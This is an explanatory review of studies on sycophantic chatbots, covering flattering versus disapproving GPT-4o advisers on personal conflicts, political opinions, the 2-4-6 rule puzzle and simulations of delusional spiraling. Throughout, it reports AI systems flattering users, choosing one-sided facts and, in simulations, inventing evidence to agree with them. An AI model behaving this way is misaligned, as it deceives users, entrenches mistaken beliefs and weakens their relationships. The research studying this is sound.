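In study 3, participants discussed a conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers recruited people who could recall a conflict similar to an example they gave, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. They instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat it as the opposite. They told both to stay polite and empathic, and not to suggest an apology unless the user asked about one. The Decoder describes two of these chats. In one, the flattering version approved of a user's decision not to invite a sister and praised how the user had communicated it. In the other, the disapproving version told a user that leaving out a brother was unjustified and brought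 up the brother's point of view.

In all three experiments, people who got the flattering replies felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship than people who got the disapproving ones:

| | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Conflict | Imagined | Imagined | Their own |
| Feeling in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
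| Willingness to repair | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

In study 3, the difference in feeling right was about one point on a seven-point scale, and the difference in willingness to repair was about half a point. The published margins of error imply a d of roughly 0.6 for feeling right and 0.25 for willingness to repair. The effect on willingness to repair may be smaller because people have reasons to apologise other than thinking they were wrong. For example, a woman can be sure she was right to leave her brother out and still say sorry because she wants to see him at New Year.

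The messages participants wrote are closer to actual behaviour than the ratings are. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattering ones. However, nobody sent these messages. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, just after they had read a reply that answered that question.

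Participants rated the flattering assistant's replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In studies 2a and 3, they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to the assistant with similar questions. Their trust in its ability (performance trust) was 6 to 8 per cent higher, and their trust in its honesty and good intentions (moral trust) was 6 to 9 per cent higher. Human flatterers mostly become better liked without seeming much more competent, but these assistants gained about equally in both kinds of trust. This may be because agreeing with someone's account of a quarrel looks like good judgment as well as kindness.

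Study 2a also varied the tone of the replies. Half used GPT-4o's usual neutral style, and half sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". Flattery raised moral trust by about 0.6 points on an eight-point scale when the style was neutral, but barely raised it when the style was friendly. Sun and Wang found something similar when they combined agreement with compliments.

But the friendly tone did not significantly change how much the flattering reply convinced people that they had been right. Readers of the friendly version did not see the flattering reply as any more honest, but they still accepted its judgment.

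### The same reply from a person or an AI

Experiments with human flatterers are hard to compare with chatbot experiments because the flatterers say different things. Study 2b avoided this problem by having participants read the neutral-style replies from study 2a, all of which GPT-4o had written. The researchers told half of the participants that the reply came from another person and half that it came from an AI.

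The AI label lowered people's opinion of the adviser. With the human label, moral trust was 1.09 points higher, performance trust 0.56 points higher, and rated quality and willingness to return each about two-thirds of a point higher. Flattery raised moral trust by 0.68 points, less than the human label did.

People trusted an opinion less when it was labeled as a machine's rather than a person's. But the label did not significantly change how right they felt they were, how willing they were to repair the relationship, or how much flattery affected either.

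This is the closest direct comparison so far of human and AI flatterers. It is evidence against the idea that people's weaker social habits with computers protect them from a computer's flattery. One explanation is that the replies contained reasons as well as a verdict. For example, the point that the expectant father tried to keep the news quiet can persuade a reader whatever she thinks of the adviser.

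The result is less precise than it sounds, though, because each combination of reply and label had only about 200 readers. Judging by the margins of error in study 2a, which was the same size, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of 0.4 points between the labels. Flattery's overall effect on feeling right was 1.55 points, so a human flatterer might be a quarter more or less effective than an AI.

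Some readers may also have doubted the human label. Maier and colleagues promised their participants that there was no deception, yet only 64 per cent of those who chatted with a real person believed they had. Readers of machine-written text in study 2b had more reason to doubt the label. Many must have believed it, since it raised moral trust by a full point, but those who doubted it would have made any difference between human and AI flatterers look smaller than it is.

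Labeling the chatbot as AI does not seem to help users either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested warnings with the same eight-turn chat and found that a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect.

Maier and colleagues used live advisers instead of labels. They asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Compared with people who talked to another participant, those who talked to ChatGPT said the advice matched and reassured their first opinion more (d = 0.63). They also found it far more trustworthy (d = 0.92). With both kinds of adviser, the more agreement people perceived, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was.

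So these participants noticed that the AI agreed with them and did not hold it against the AI. They may not have thought of the agreement as flattery, because they were asked only whether the advice was in line with their opinion, not whether the agreement was deserved. ChatGPT also earned some of their trust by writing more, an average of 525 words per conversation compared with 65 from the human advisers, and by giving more facts and reasons. This may be why people preferred the AI here but the human in study 2b, where the words were the same.

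The amounts people gave did not differ significantly between the three groups. This is weak evidence that they resisted flattery, because someone who plans to give £25 will usually still give £25 if an adviser approves. Any harm would come from people not reconsidering their plans when a less agreeable adviser might have prompted them to, but the human advisers hardly ever challenged anyone.

### Replies that sounded objective

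Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives an example of a flattering reply in neutral language. A user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship beyond money. The reply did not say the user was right, and it could pass for a detached counsellor's view.

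Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the flattering assistants "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to Stanford University, participants described flattering and non-flattering assistants as objective at the same rate, which suggests that they could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. After reading a reply or finishing a chat, participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues found that 7 per cent of comments about the flattering assistant and 8 per cent of those about the disapproving one mentioned that the AI was objective or unbiased. More than nine in ten participants did not mention this, so the comments are weak evidence of what most of them had noticed. The disapproving assistant was not objective either, since the researchers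 had designed it to find fault. Perceptive users would have called neither assistant objective, so the two rates would have been similar for them too.

In Study 2b, all participants rated how objective the adviser was. The more objective they thought it was, the more flattery increased their sense of being in the right and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship. This is some of the first evidence that people who notice a chatbot's bias also tend to resist it more.

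This finding does not show that noticing flattery protects people from it. Participants rated the adviser after reading the reply, and those the reply had convinced would naturally call the adviser fair. Someone who already felt guilty about a conflict with her sister-in-law might reject the flattering reply and then call the adviser biased because she disagreed with it. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change how objective an adviser seems without changing its advice. Labeling the adviser as human or AI came close to this, and the effect of flattery stayed about the same.

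Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University that users know models flatter them but do not know that this makes them more self-centred and more morally dogmatic. The experiments support the second claim better than the first, because the ratings in the paper did not include a question about whether the assistant had flattered the user.

### Flattery or disapproval

The experiments compared flattery with disapproval, but none had a group that got neutral advice or no advice, so they cannot show which of the two influenced people.

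In study 3, the published percentages imply that people's average rating of how much they were in the right was about 5.2 out of 7 after the flattering chat and 4.2 after the disapproving one. Flattery accounts for the whole difference if they would have said 4.2 without any chat, but for none of it if they would have said 5.2, in which case the disapproving chat lowered their rating by a point. People who have had months to think about a quarrel may well have settled on an account that favors them before they open a chatbot.

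Disapproval may have caused much of the effect in the three experiments. By the same calculation, the flattered groups' averages barely varied, at about 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2, while the groups that met with disapproval averaged about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2. The effect was smaller in study 3 mainly because criticism swayed people less when the conflict was their own. But this comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different conflicts and people may have started with different views.

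The same doubt applies to trust. People may have rated the flattering assistant higher because they liked it, or rated the other one lower because it scolded them.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks this comparison and explain why it is hard to make. When they tested neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Someone who asks whether she was wrong in a family argument at Christmas, and gets a balanced reply, may conclude that she wasn't. One way around this is to have some participants skip the chat, as *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did in decision tasks.

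The disapproving assistant was also the less realistic of the two. When the researchers gave the participants' conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, these models endorsed the users' actions about as often as the flattering assistant had. Study 3 is therefore best read as comparing something like a default assistant of 2025 with a determined critic. It shows that people who consult the first end up surer of themselves than people who consult the second, but not that they become surer than they were before the conversation.

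### Flattering, neutral and challenging assistants

In May 2026, Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford and several of the Stanford researchers published *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which used a neutral comparison. It reports five studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. The assistants all ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

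The flattering assistant agreed with and supported what the user said. The neutral one was meant to give several points of view without taking a side. GPT-4o tends to agree with users even without instructions to do so, so the researchers ran each neutral reply through the model again to remove any validation. Two of the studies also had a challenging assistant, which questioned the user's reasoning and offered counterarguments.

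In the first study, 228 people answered questions about what kinds of support they want when they need advice, but did not talk to a chatbot. They valued understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both.

In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral assistant. Those who had the flattering one said it gave them more recognition (d = 0.73), more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more certainty about what to do next (d = 0.39), but they did not rate its information as significantly better (d = 0.07). These users could apparently enjoy the support without mistaking it for better information. Cheng and colleagues' participants considered the flattering assistant more capable, but they were in effect comparing it with one that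 told them they were wrong.

The third study asked 592 people to think ahead to discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. After using the flattering assistant, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Someone who feels this way may never talk to the brother who would tell her she was unfair, and so lose a chance to correct the flattery.

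### Three weeks of flattery

Most experiments on flattery end after one conversation. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, says that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Scientific American). Users might also become more suspicious with experience.

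Ibrahim and colleagues tested longer use with 1,364 American adults. They assigned each person the flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

The participants could tell how their assistant behaved. At the end, they rated how much it had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched how the researchers had designed it. But they may still have thought they deserved the support.

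Users did not tire of the flattering assistant. After each session, they felt better and more understood than users of the other two assistants, found the conversation more helpful, and were more inclined to act on the advice. Feeling understood increased over the three weeks, and faster with the flattering assistant than with the neutral one, although neither kept any memory of earlier conversations. If users had been growing suspicious, their ratings should have fallen. But three weeks may be too short for suspicion to develop, and participants earning a bonus for finishing had a reason to come back whatever they thought of the assistant.

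By the end, users of the flattering assistant were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of users of the neutral assistant (d = 0.19). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20), although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

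The effects on users' judgment were less clear. Users of the flattering assistant felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. They were no less humble about their opinions than the neutral group (d = 0.01), and they did not rate themselves significantly higher against the average person (d = 0.06). In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering assistant did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one.

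These results suggest that disapproval accounted for much of the large gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. If so, flattery mostly leaves people's views unchanged, but deprives them of criticism that might have changed their minds. Carro's participants and the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* missed out in the same way.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable, however. Ibrahim and colleagues did not report how far participants felt in the right or whether they wanted to apologise, which were the main outcomes in the Science paper. A woman can become surer that she did nothing wrong without blaming her brother any more than before. The difference between the flattering and neutral assistants would also have been smaller if people took the neutral one to be quietly approving, as they did in the Stanford researchers' trials. Users of the flattering assistant were more willing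 to act on its advice, which was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user than the other assistants' advice. Flattery could therefore change what people do about a quarrel even if it barely changes whom they blame.

### Choosing between the three

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, labelled Model A, B and C, and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering assistant, compared with a third expected by chance.

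People who picked the flattering assistant tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say theirs gave the most objective advice. So many people seem to have wanted something other than objectivity, and they generally did not choose the flattering assistant because they thought it was the most objective. They resemble the Reddit users who recognised ChatGPT's validation and valued it.

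Unlike most users, these participants could compare a flattering reply with two others on the same problem within a few minutes. The comparison did not put most of them off the flattering assistant. But they exchanged only three messages with each assistant, and the researchers asked which one they wanted to keep talking to. Someone who soon had to decide whether to leave a marriage might choose differently.

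## Political and moral discussions, 2025 and 2026

On a political question, a chatbot can draw on statistics and studies the user has never heard of and choose which ones to mention, whereas in a family quarrel it knows little more than what the user has told it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how flattering chatbots affect people's political opinions and whether people consider such chatbots biased. Its three experiments had 3,285 participants and covered gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

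### Opinions before and after a chat

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans in four groups had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to affirm the participant's perspective. Another discussed it with a version instructed to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. A third discussed it with GPT-4o without added instructions. The control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

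A chat about pets should barely change people's opinions on gun control, so researchers can compare the other chatbots with it to see which ones changed opinions. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts had no such comparison.

Participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the chat. The researchers looked at how strongly each person leaned to either side (extremity). Flattery pushes supporters one way and opponents the other, so most of its effect would cancel out in a simple average of support.

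*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group, and disagreeing chatbots also lowered certainty across the experiments. If the 2.68 points are also a difference from the control group, the two chatbots left people about five points apart, and flattery accounts for slightly more than half of that gap.

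So in this case flattery did more than spare people criticism, but the shifts were small. Someone who rated her support for gun control at 75 out of 100 would have moved to about 78 at most. A rating given just after a chat also doesn't show whether the change lasted.

GPT-4o without added instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. Iyer takes this to mean that it did not behave like a flattering chatbot here. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, however, it readily sided with participants in their personal conflicts. The same assistant may therefore be more careful about taking a user's side on political issues such as gun control than in personal conflicts.

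The second experiment had 1,019 participants and used GPT-5 for discussions of the other three topics. Across the research, people enjoyed the flattering chatbots more and tended to choose them over the disagreeing ones.

People who had talked to a flattering chatbot also rated themselves higher, relative to the average person, on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the chatbot's instructions were to affirm a political opinion. The boost may not last, since Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind after three weeks. But they compared flattery with a neutral assistant, which is a stricter comparison than with an assistant that disagrees.

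### One-sided facts and validation

A chatbot that takes the user's side often tells her that her view makes sense and also gives her evidence for it. The third experiment, with 1,183 participants, separated the two. It used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and split both the flattering and the disagreeing chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that did not.

For example, the flattering version with facts might tell a supporter of gun control about a study linking stricter laws to fewer deaths. The flattering version without facts might say that her concern is understandable and she has clearly thought about the subject. The disagreeing version with facts might cite figures on how often people use guns in self-defense, while the one without facts might just ask whether she had considered people who live far from a police station.

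When the chatbots supplied facts, people ended up with more extreme opinions after the flattering version than after the disagreeing one, but Iyer reports no difference when the chatbots supplied none. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's opinions were. Validation, however, explained why people enjoyed the flattering chatbots.

Validation may still have a small effect on opinions. If the five groups, including a control group, were about equal in size, each had about 240 people, and an experiment of that size can easily miss an effect smaller than d = 0.2. The flattering chatbot's facts made people's views more extreme, but the disagreeing chatbot's facts may also have made views more moderate, which would explain part of the difference between the two versions with facts.

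Even so, the result is bad news for anyone who relies on noticing praise, or who skips the compliments as one Reddit user did, because on a political question the text after the compliments is what changes people's minds. Checking the facts would not necessarily help either, since they could all be true and the user would still not know which facts were missing.

She also never sees what the chatbot tells other people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which models how such replies affect beliefs, gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer or, instead, whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes either way. Each answer can sound well informed on its own, so the problem is obvious only to someone who sees both.

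Onlookers do not seem to rate a chatbot's information lower when it agrees uncritically with the user, either. Rehani and colleagues had people read other users' conversations. The more obsequious the chatbot seemed, the worse readers thought its information was (correlations of −0.27 and −0.33 in two studies), but their ratings had almost no relation to how uncritically it agreed with the user (−0.08 and 0.00).

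Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery, compared with neutral advice, barely changed whom people blamed for a personal conflict. The role of facts might also help explain this result. A chatbot can offer a user new interpretations of her quarrel with her brother, but it can't cite studies about him. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing quarrels with political questions in one experiment.

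### Which chatbot seemed biased

Participants also judged how biased the chatbots were. They saw the flattering ones as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

The participants in these experiments enjoyed the flattering chatbot and also thought it was fair, which suggests that they had not noticed its bias. If they had noticed that it was taking their side and enjoyed it anyway, they would have rated it as both enjoyable and biased. Many of the Reddit users who valued ChatGPT's validation seem to have seen ChatGPT that way.

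The evidence here is more direct than in the experiments on personal advice, where it came mainly from the minority of participants who mentioned objectivity in their comments. Rathje and colleagues measured perceived bias directly and found a large difference, in the opposite direction from what we would expect if people saw through flattery.

The participants had some reason to see the disagreeing chatbot as biased, since it was instructed to question whatever they believed. They were more clearly mistaken in seeing the flattering chatbot as unbiased. The participants included roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the flattering chatbot was telling people on both sides of the same issue that they were right, and it could not have been giving all of them a balanced account.

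Some participants may have noticed that the chatbot agreed with them but not considered it biased, because they thought any fair-minded adviser would have agreed too.

Disagreement may also just be easier to notice. Rehani and colleagues used conversations, which Rathje had supplied, about either moral or personal matters. In their second study, readers rated how uncritically each chatbot agreed with the user, on a five-point scale:

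| | Moral conversations | Personal conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering chatbot | 4.36 | 4.56 |
| Challenging chatbot | 2.39 | 3.04 |

Readers' ratings of the two chatbots differed more in the moral conversations because the challenging chatbot seemed more critical there. It may have been more critical, since the same instructions could produce harsher arguments about right and wrong than about someone's personal life. Readers rated the flattering chatbot about the same on both subjects, so flattery was no more noticeable when the subject was moral.

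### When agreement is a reason to trust a source

The bias ratings have a more charitable explanation. Someone with good reason to think that gun control saves lives also has some reason to think better of a source that agrees than of one that doesn't. People judge newspapers and experts this way all the time, often sensibly.

A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure of a claim about gun control. Before the chat, she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good source, which is right 90 per cent of the time, or a poor one, which is right only half the time. The chance that a good source agrees with her is

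0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The first term covers the case where she and the source are both right, and the second the case where both are wrong. A poor source agrees with her with probability 0.5. If the chatbot agrees, the probability that it is a good source rises from 50 per cent to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60 per cent. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34 per cent.

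So she should trust the agreeing chatbot more, and disagreement should lower her trust more than agreement raises it. The participants' ratings followed a similar pattern, with the disagreeing chatbot rated lowest. She has reasoned correctly from what she believed, so she has not fallen for flattery.

But the calculation assumes that the chatbot's answer does not depend on hers. If the alternative to a good source is instead a flatterer that agrees with everybody, agreement should make her slightly more suspicious, because the probability that the chatbot is a good source falls from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent (0.74 / 1.74). Disagreement would prove that the chatbot was not a flatterer. Someone who took this possibility seriously would therefore tend to trust the chatbot more if it disagreed, the opposite of what participants did.

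The charitable explanation therefore works only if people gave little thought to whether the chatbot was adapting its answer to them. They would still have failed to notice flattery, but because they lacked a piece of information rather than because they were vain. This failure may not be specific to AI, since Maier and colleagues' participants also found human advisers less manipulative the more the advisers seemed to agree with them.

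Researchers could ask participants what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite opinion. If a supporter of gun control thinks the chatbot would have told an opponent the same things, she has taken its agreement as independent evidence. If she thinks it would have agreed with the opponent too but still calls it unbiased, she has noticed the flattery and must mean something else by "unbiased", perhaps that what it told her was correct.

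Researchers could also study people with no firm opinion. In the first calculation, someone who is only 50 per cent sure learns nothing about a source from whether it agrees with her, so she should consider both chatbots equally fair. If people like her also judged the flattering chatbot to be less biased, their beliefs about the issue could not explain that judgment, but the pleasure of being agreed with might.

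A third test would have other people read the same conversations. Readers who share the user's opinion have the same reason to think the chatbot accurate, but it has not flattered them. If they also call it unbiased, the shared opinion probably explains the user's judgment. If they spot the bias and the user does not, the difference comes from being the target of the flattery, as in the older experiments with human flatterers.

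AI models could provide a benchmark for such a test. Rehani and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate 838 conversations, and all three distinguished the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones more sharply than human readers had (d between 4.5 and 5.1).

### Making a chatbot seem biased

Seeing a chatbot as biased might not make its arguments less persuasive. Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether participants' ratings of objectivity were a cause or a result of being convinced.

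*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) avoided this problem by changing how biased a chatbot seemed. 2,144 people who held a misconception about economic policy discussed it with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some saw a short message indicating that the chatbot was biased against their political party. The chatbot persuaded these people 28 per cent less than it persuaded a neutral control group.

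The message therefore made people more resistant, but ChatGPT still had nearly three-quarters of its influence. The message may have worked partly by changing the conversation, since people who expect bias may argue more and get different replies.

In this case, the suspicion did harm because ChatGPT was trying to correct a mistake. Rathje and colleagues' participants considered a disagreeing chatbot highly biased even though no one had suggested it was. If that impression weakens a chatbot's influence in the same way, people resist a chatbot that might correct them more than one that tells them they were right.

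Persuading people that a flattering chatbot is biased might reduce its influence too. If the reduction were also 28 per cent, the 2.68-point rise in extremity would shrink to about 1.9 points. But the message in this experiment warned of bias against people's own party. A warning that a chatbot is biased in their favour may bother them less, especially if they think their side is right.

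## Why a suspicious user can still be misled: models of early 2026

In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, one-sided facts changed people's opinions, while validation mostly made the chat more enjoyable. So an assistant that flatters a user by picking out evidence for what she already thinks could make her surer of it, even if she is indifferent to praise and reasons well from what she reads.

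Two papers from February 2026 modeled this idea mathematically. In these models, the user's considered opinion itself goes wrong, whereas in the account based on explicit and implicit attitudes, that opinion is sound but a pleasant first reaction persists despite it.

### Evidence chosen to fit

Both models use Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest to apply to odds, which are the chance that a belief is true divided by the chance that it is false:

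new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1, that a café would do well on her street. She asks an assistant, which mentions a fact in her favour, such as the queues at the nearest bakery. The chance of a supporting fact turning up is 80 per cent if she is right and 40 per cent if she is wrong. If the assistant picked the fact without regard to her opinion, the fact doubles her odds to 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance.

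Now suppose she suspects that the assistant chooses half of its replies to please her, and that it can always find a supporting fact when it does. The chance of a supporting reply is then 0.9 if she is right (half of 1 plus half of 0.8) and 0.7 if she is wrong (half of 1 plus half of 0.4). A supporting reply multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises her confidence to 66 per cent, an increase of 6 points instead of 15.

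If the assistant chooses every reply to please her, even that is too much. She would have received a supporting reply whether or not the café was a good idea, so the reply is not evidence and she should still be 60 per cent sure. Her mistake also accumulates, because each such reply multiplies her odds by 1.29, and after ten she is about 95 per cent sure.

She could protect herself by asking what a run of agreement reveals about the assistant. An honest one would produce ten supporting facts in a row only about 11 per cent of the time, even if she were right. How much this helps depends on what kinds of assistant she thinks possible:

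| What she assumes about the assistant | After one supporting reply | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| It never chooses replies to please her | 75% | 99.9% |
| It chooses exactly half of them to please her | 66% | 95% |
| It could do so at any rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | 66% | 80% |
| It does so either always or never, both equally likely | 66% | 62% |
| It always does so | 60% | 60% |

The three users in the middle rows start out equally suspicious and react identically to one reply, but end up with very different levels of confidence. The user who thinks the assistant is either wholly honest or a complete flatterer becomes 68 per cent confident after three replies, then less confident as she realises it is a flatterer. The user who considers every rate of flattery possible grows more confident with each reply but never passes 82 per cent. Her gains shrink because the longer the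 agreement lasts, the more likely it seems to her that the assistant flatters nearly every time.

These figures apply only if each reply contains a new fact. If the assistant keeps rewording the same fact, the user should count it only once.

### Guessing a rule

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University, models a user who assumes the assistant is honest. She tells the assistant her current theory, and it gives her examples of what would occur if the theory were true. She treats them as examples drawn from the world.

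If the examples came from the world, she would gradually settle on the theory closest to the truth. Batista and Griffiths prove that with the flattering assistant, people on average make no progress toward the truth. Suppose that of 100 people choosing between two theories, 60 propose theory A and 40 propose theory B. If the assistant keeps giving each person examples that fit their theory, about 60 will end up certain of A and about 40 certain of B. The group will be as divided as it was at the start, whichever theory is true.

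The researchers tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

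The chatbot had several versions, which chose these sequences differently. If someone guessed "increases by 2", one version would offer 8-10-12, which fits the guess, and another would offer 2-8-14, which contradicts it. A third version took random even numbers from a list and ignored the guess. The default assistant had no instructions about how to choose.

| Sequences the chatbot offered | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
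|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default assistant | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People using the default assistant did no better than those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Every example followed the true rule, so the chatbots misled people without showing them false examples.

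Praise did not seem to cause the harm either. A fifth version had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, but none about which sequences to offer, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. The evidence people saw made the difference, much as in the political experiments.

The contradicting version did not do statistically significantly better than the confirming one (14.1 against 8.4 per cent), although Batista and Griffiths had predicted a difference. A likely reason is that an example chosen to break one guess can still fit a similar one. After seeing 2-8-14, someone can move from "increases by 2" to "increases by the same amount each time", while a random sequence such as 40-6-18 rules out both.

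The default assistant raised users' confidence only slightly, but random examples cut it by more than half the scale. Most people who saw random examples still failed to find the rule, but they learned that they didn't know it. The default assistant's users mainly missed out on that doubt.

More people dropped out when the examples were random, which could have made that version's results look better than they were. About 16 per cent of its users gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent in the confirming version. But even if every dropout from the random version is counted as a failure, about 25 per cent of its users found the rule, four times the default rate.

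The puzzle was abstract and nothing depended on it, so people may be harder to move on questions they care about. The default assistant also may not have been trying to please anyone. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have taken a request for help as a request for confirmation, or just continued the pattern in the conversation. Nobody warned the participants about how the chatbot chose its examples, so the experiment tested trusting users rather than suspicious ones.

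### A hundred rounds of agreement

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models both kinds of user to explain how some people become highly confident of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 such cases.

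No people took part in this study. A simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and starts out 50 per cent sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, at random but in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time and says the opposite the rest of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two news items that she cannot see. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth.
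3. The chatbot reports one item. In an impartial round, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. In a flattering round, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The researchers varied the share of rounds in which the chatbot flattered the user and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99 per cent sure that vaccines were dangerous.

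For a user who assumes the chatbot is impartial, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), up or down. She passes 99 per cent confidence once the reports against vaccines outnumber those in favour by 12. With an impartial chatbot, this happens by bad luck in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations. Spirals became significantly more common even when the chatbot flattered in only 10 per cent of rounds. When it flattered in every round, they happened in half of all conversations, because she heard only her own opinion repeated and the outcome depended on which opinion she happened to state first.

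Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random rather than to please the user, and it caused fewer spirals. Random errors partly cancel out, but flattery builds on itself because each report changes what the user believes, which affects what she says next and what the chatbot then tells her.

Restricting the chatbot to true items reduced the risk but did not remove it. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a flattering chatbot can find a true item that supports her view 64 per cent of the time, because only one of the two available items has to support it. An item picked at random would support it 40 per cent of the time. If the chatbot flatters in every round, it will on average show her more true items against vaccines than for them once her belief that they are safe has dropped below about 29 per cent. Three unfavourable items at the start are enough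 to lower her belief that far.

### When the user expects flattery

The suspicious user in the simulation knows exactly how a flattering chatbot picks its reports, but not how often this one flatters. She begins by treating every rate of flattery as equally likely, like the user in the third row of the first table. After each report, she revises her beliefs about vaccines and about how often the chatbot flatters together.

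A suspicious user can learn how often the chatbot flatters her because flattering reports match what she says. If she hears good news about vaccines whenever she calls them safe and bad news whenever she calls them dangerous, the chatbot is probably flattering her. On average, the simulated users estimated the rate of flattery correctly. Those with a chatbot that flattered heavily stopped relying on it, and their confidence stayed near 50 per cent, while those with a mostly impartial one learned the truth.

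Suspicion made spirals much rarer at every rate of flattery. But when the chatbot flattered in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds, the risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent the risk declined, since constant flattery is easy to recognise. A chatbot limited to true items remained a risk at every rate from 20 per cent upwards, and it misled suspicious users more often than one that could invent things. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery than inventions do.

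The user also gets worse at detecting flattery as she becomes more confident. While she is unsure, she voices both opinions and can see whether the chatbot's reports change sides with her. Once she is almost certain that vaccines are dangerous, she nearly always says so, and steady agreement could mean either that the chatbot is flattering her or that she is right. The woman in Beijing who asked about a quarrel from her boyfriend's point of view avoided this problem by stating an opinion she did not hold.

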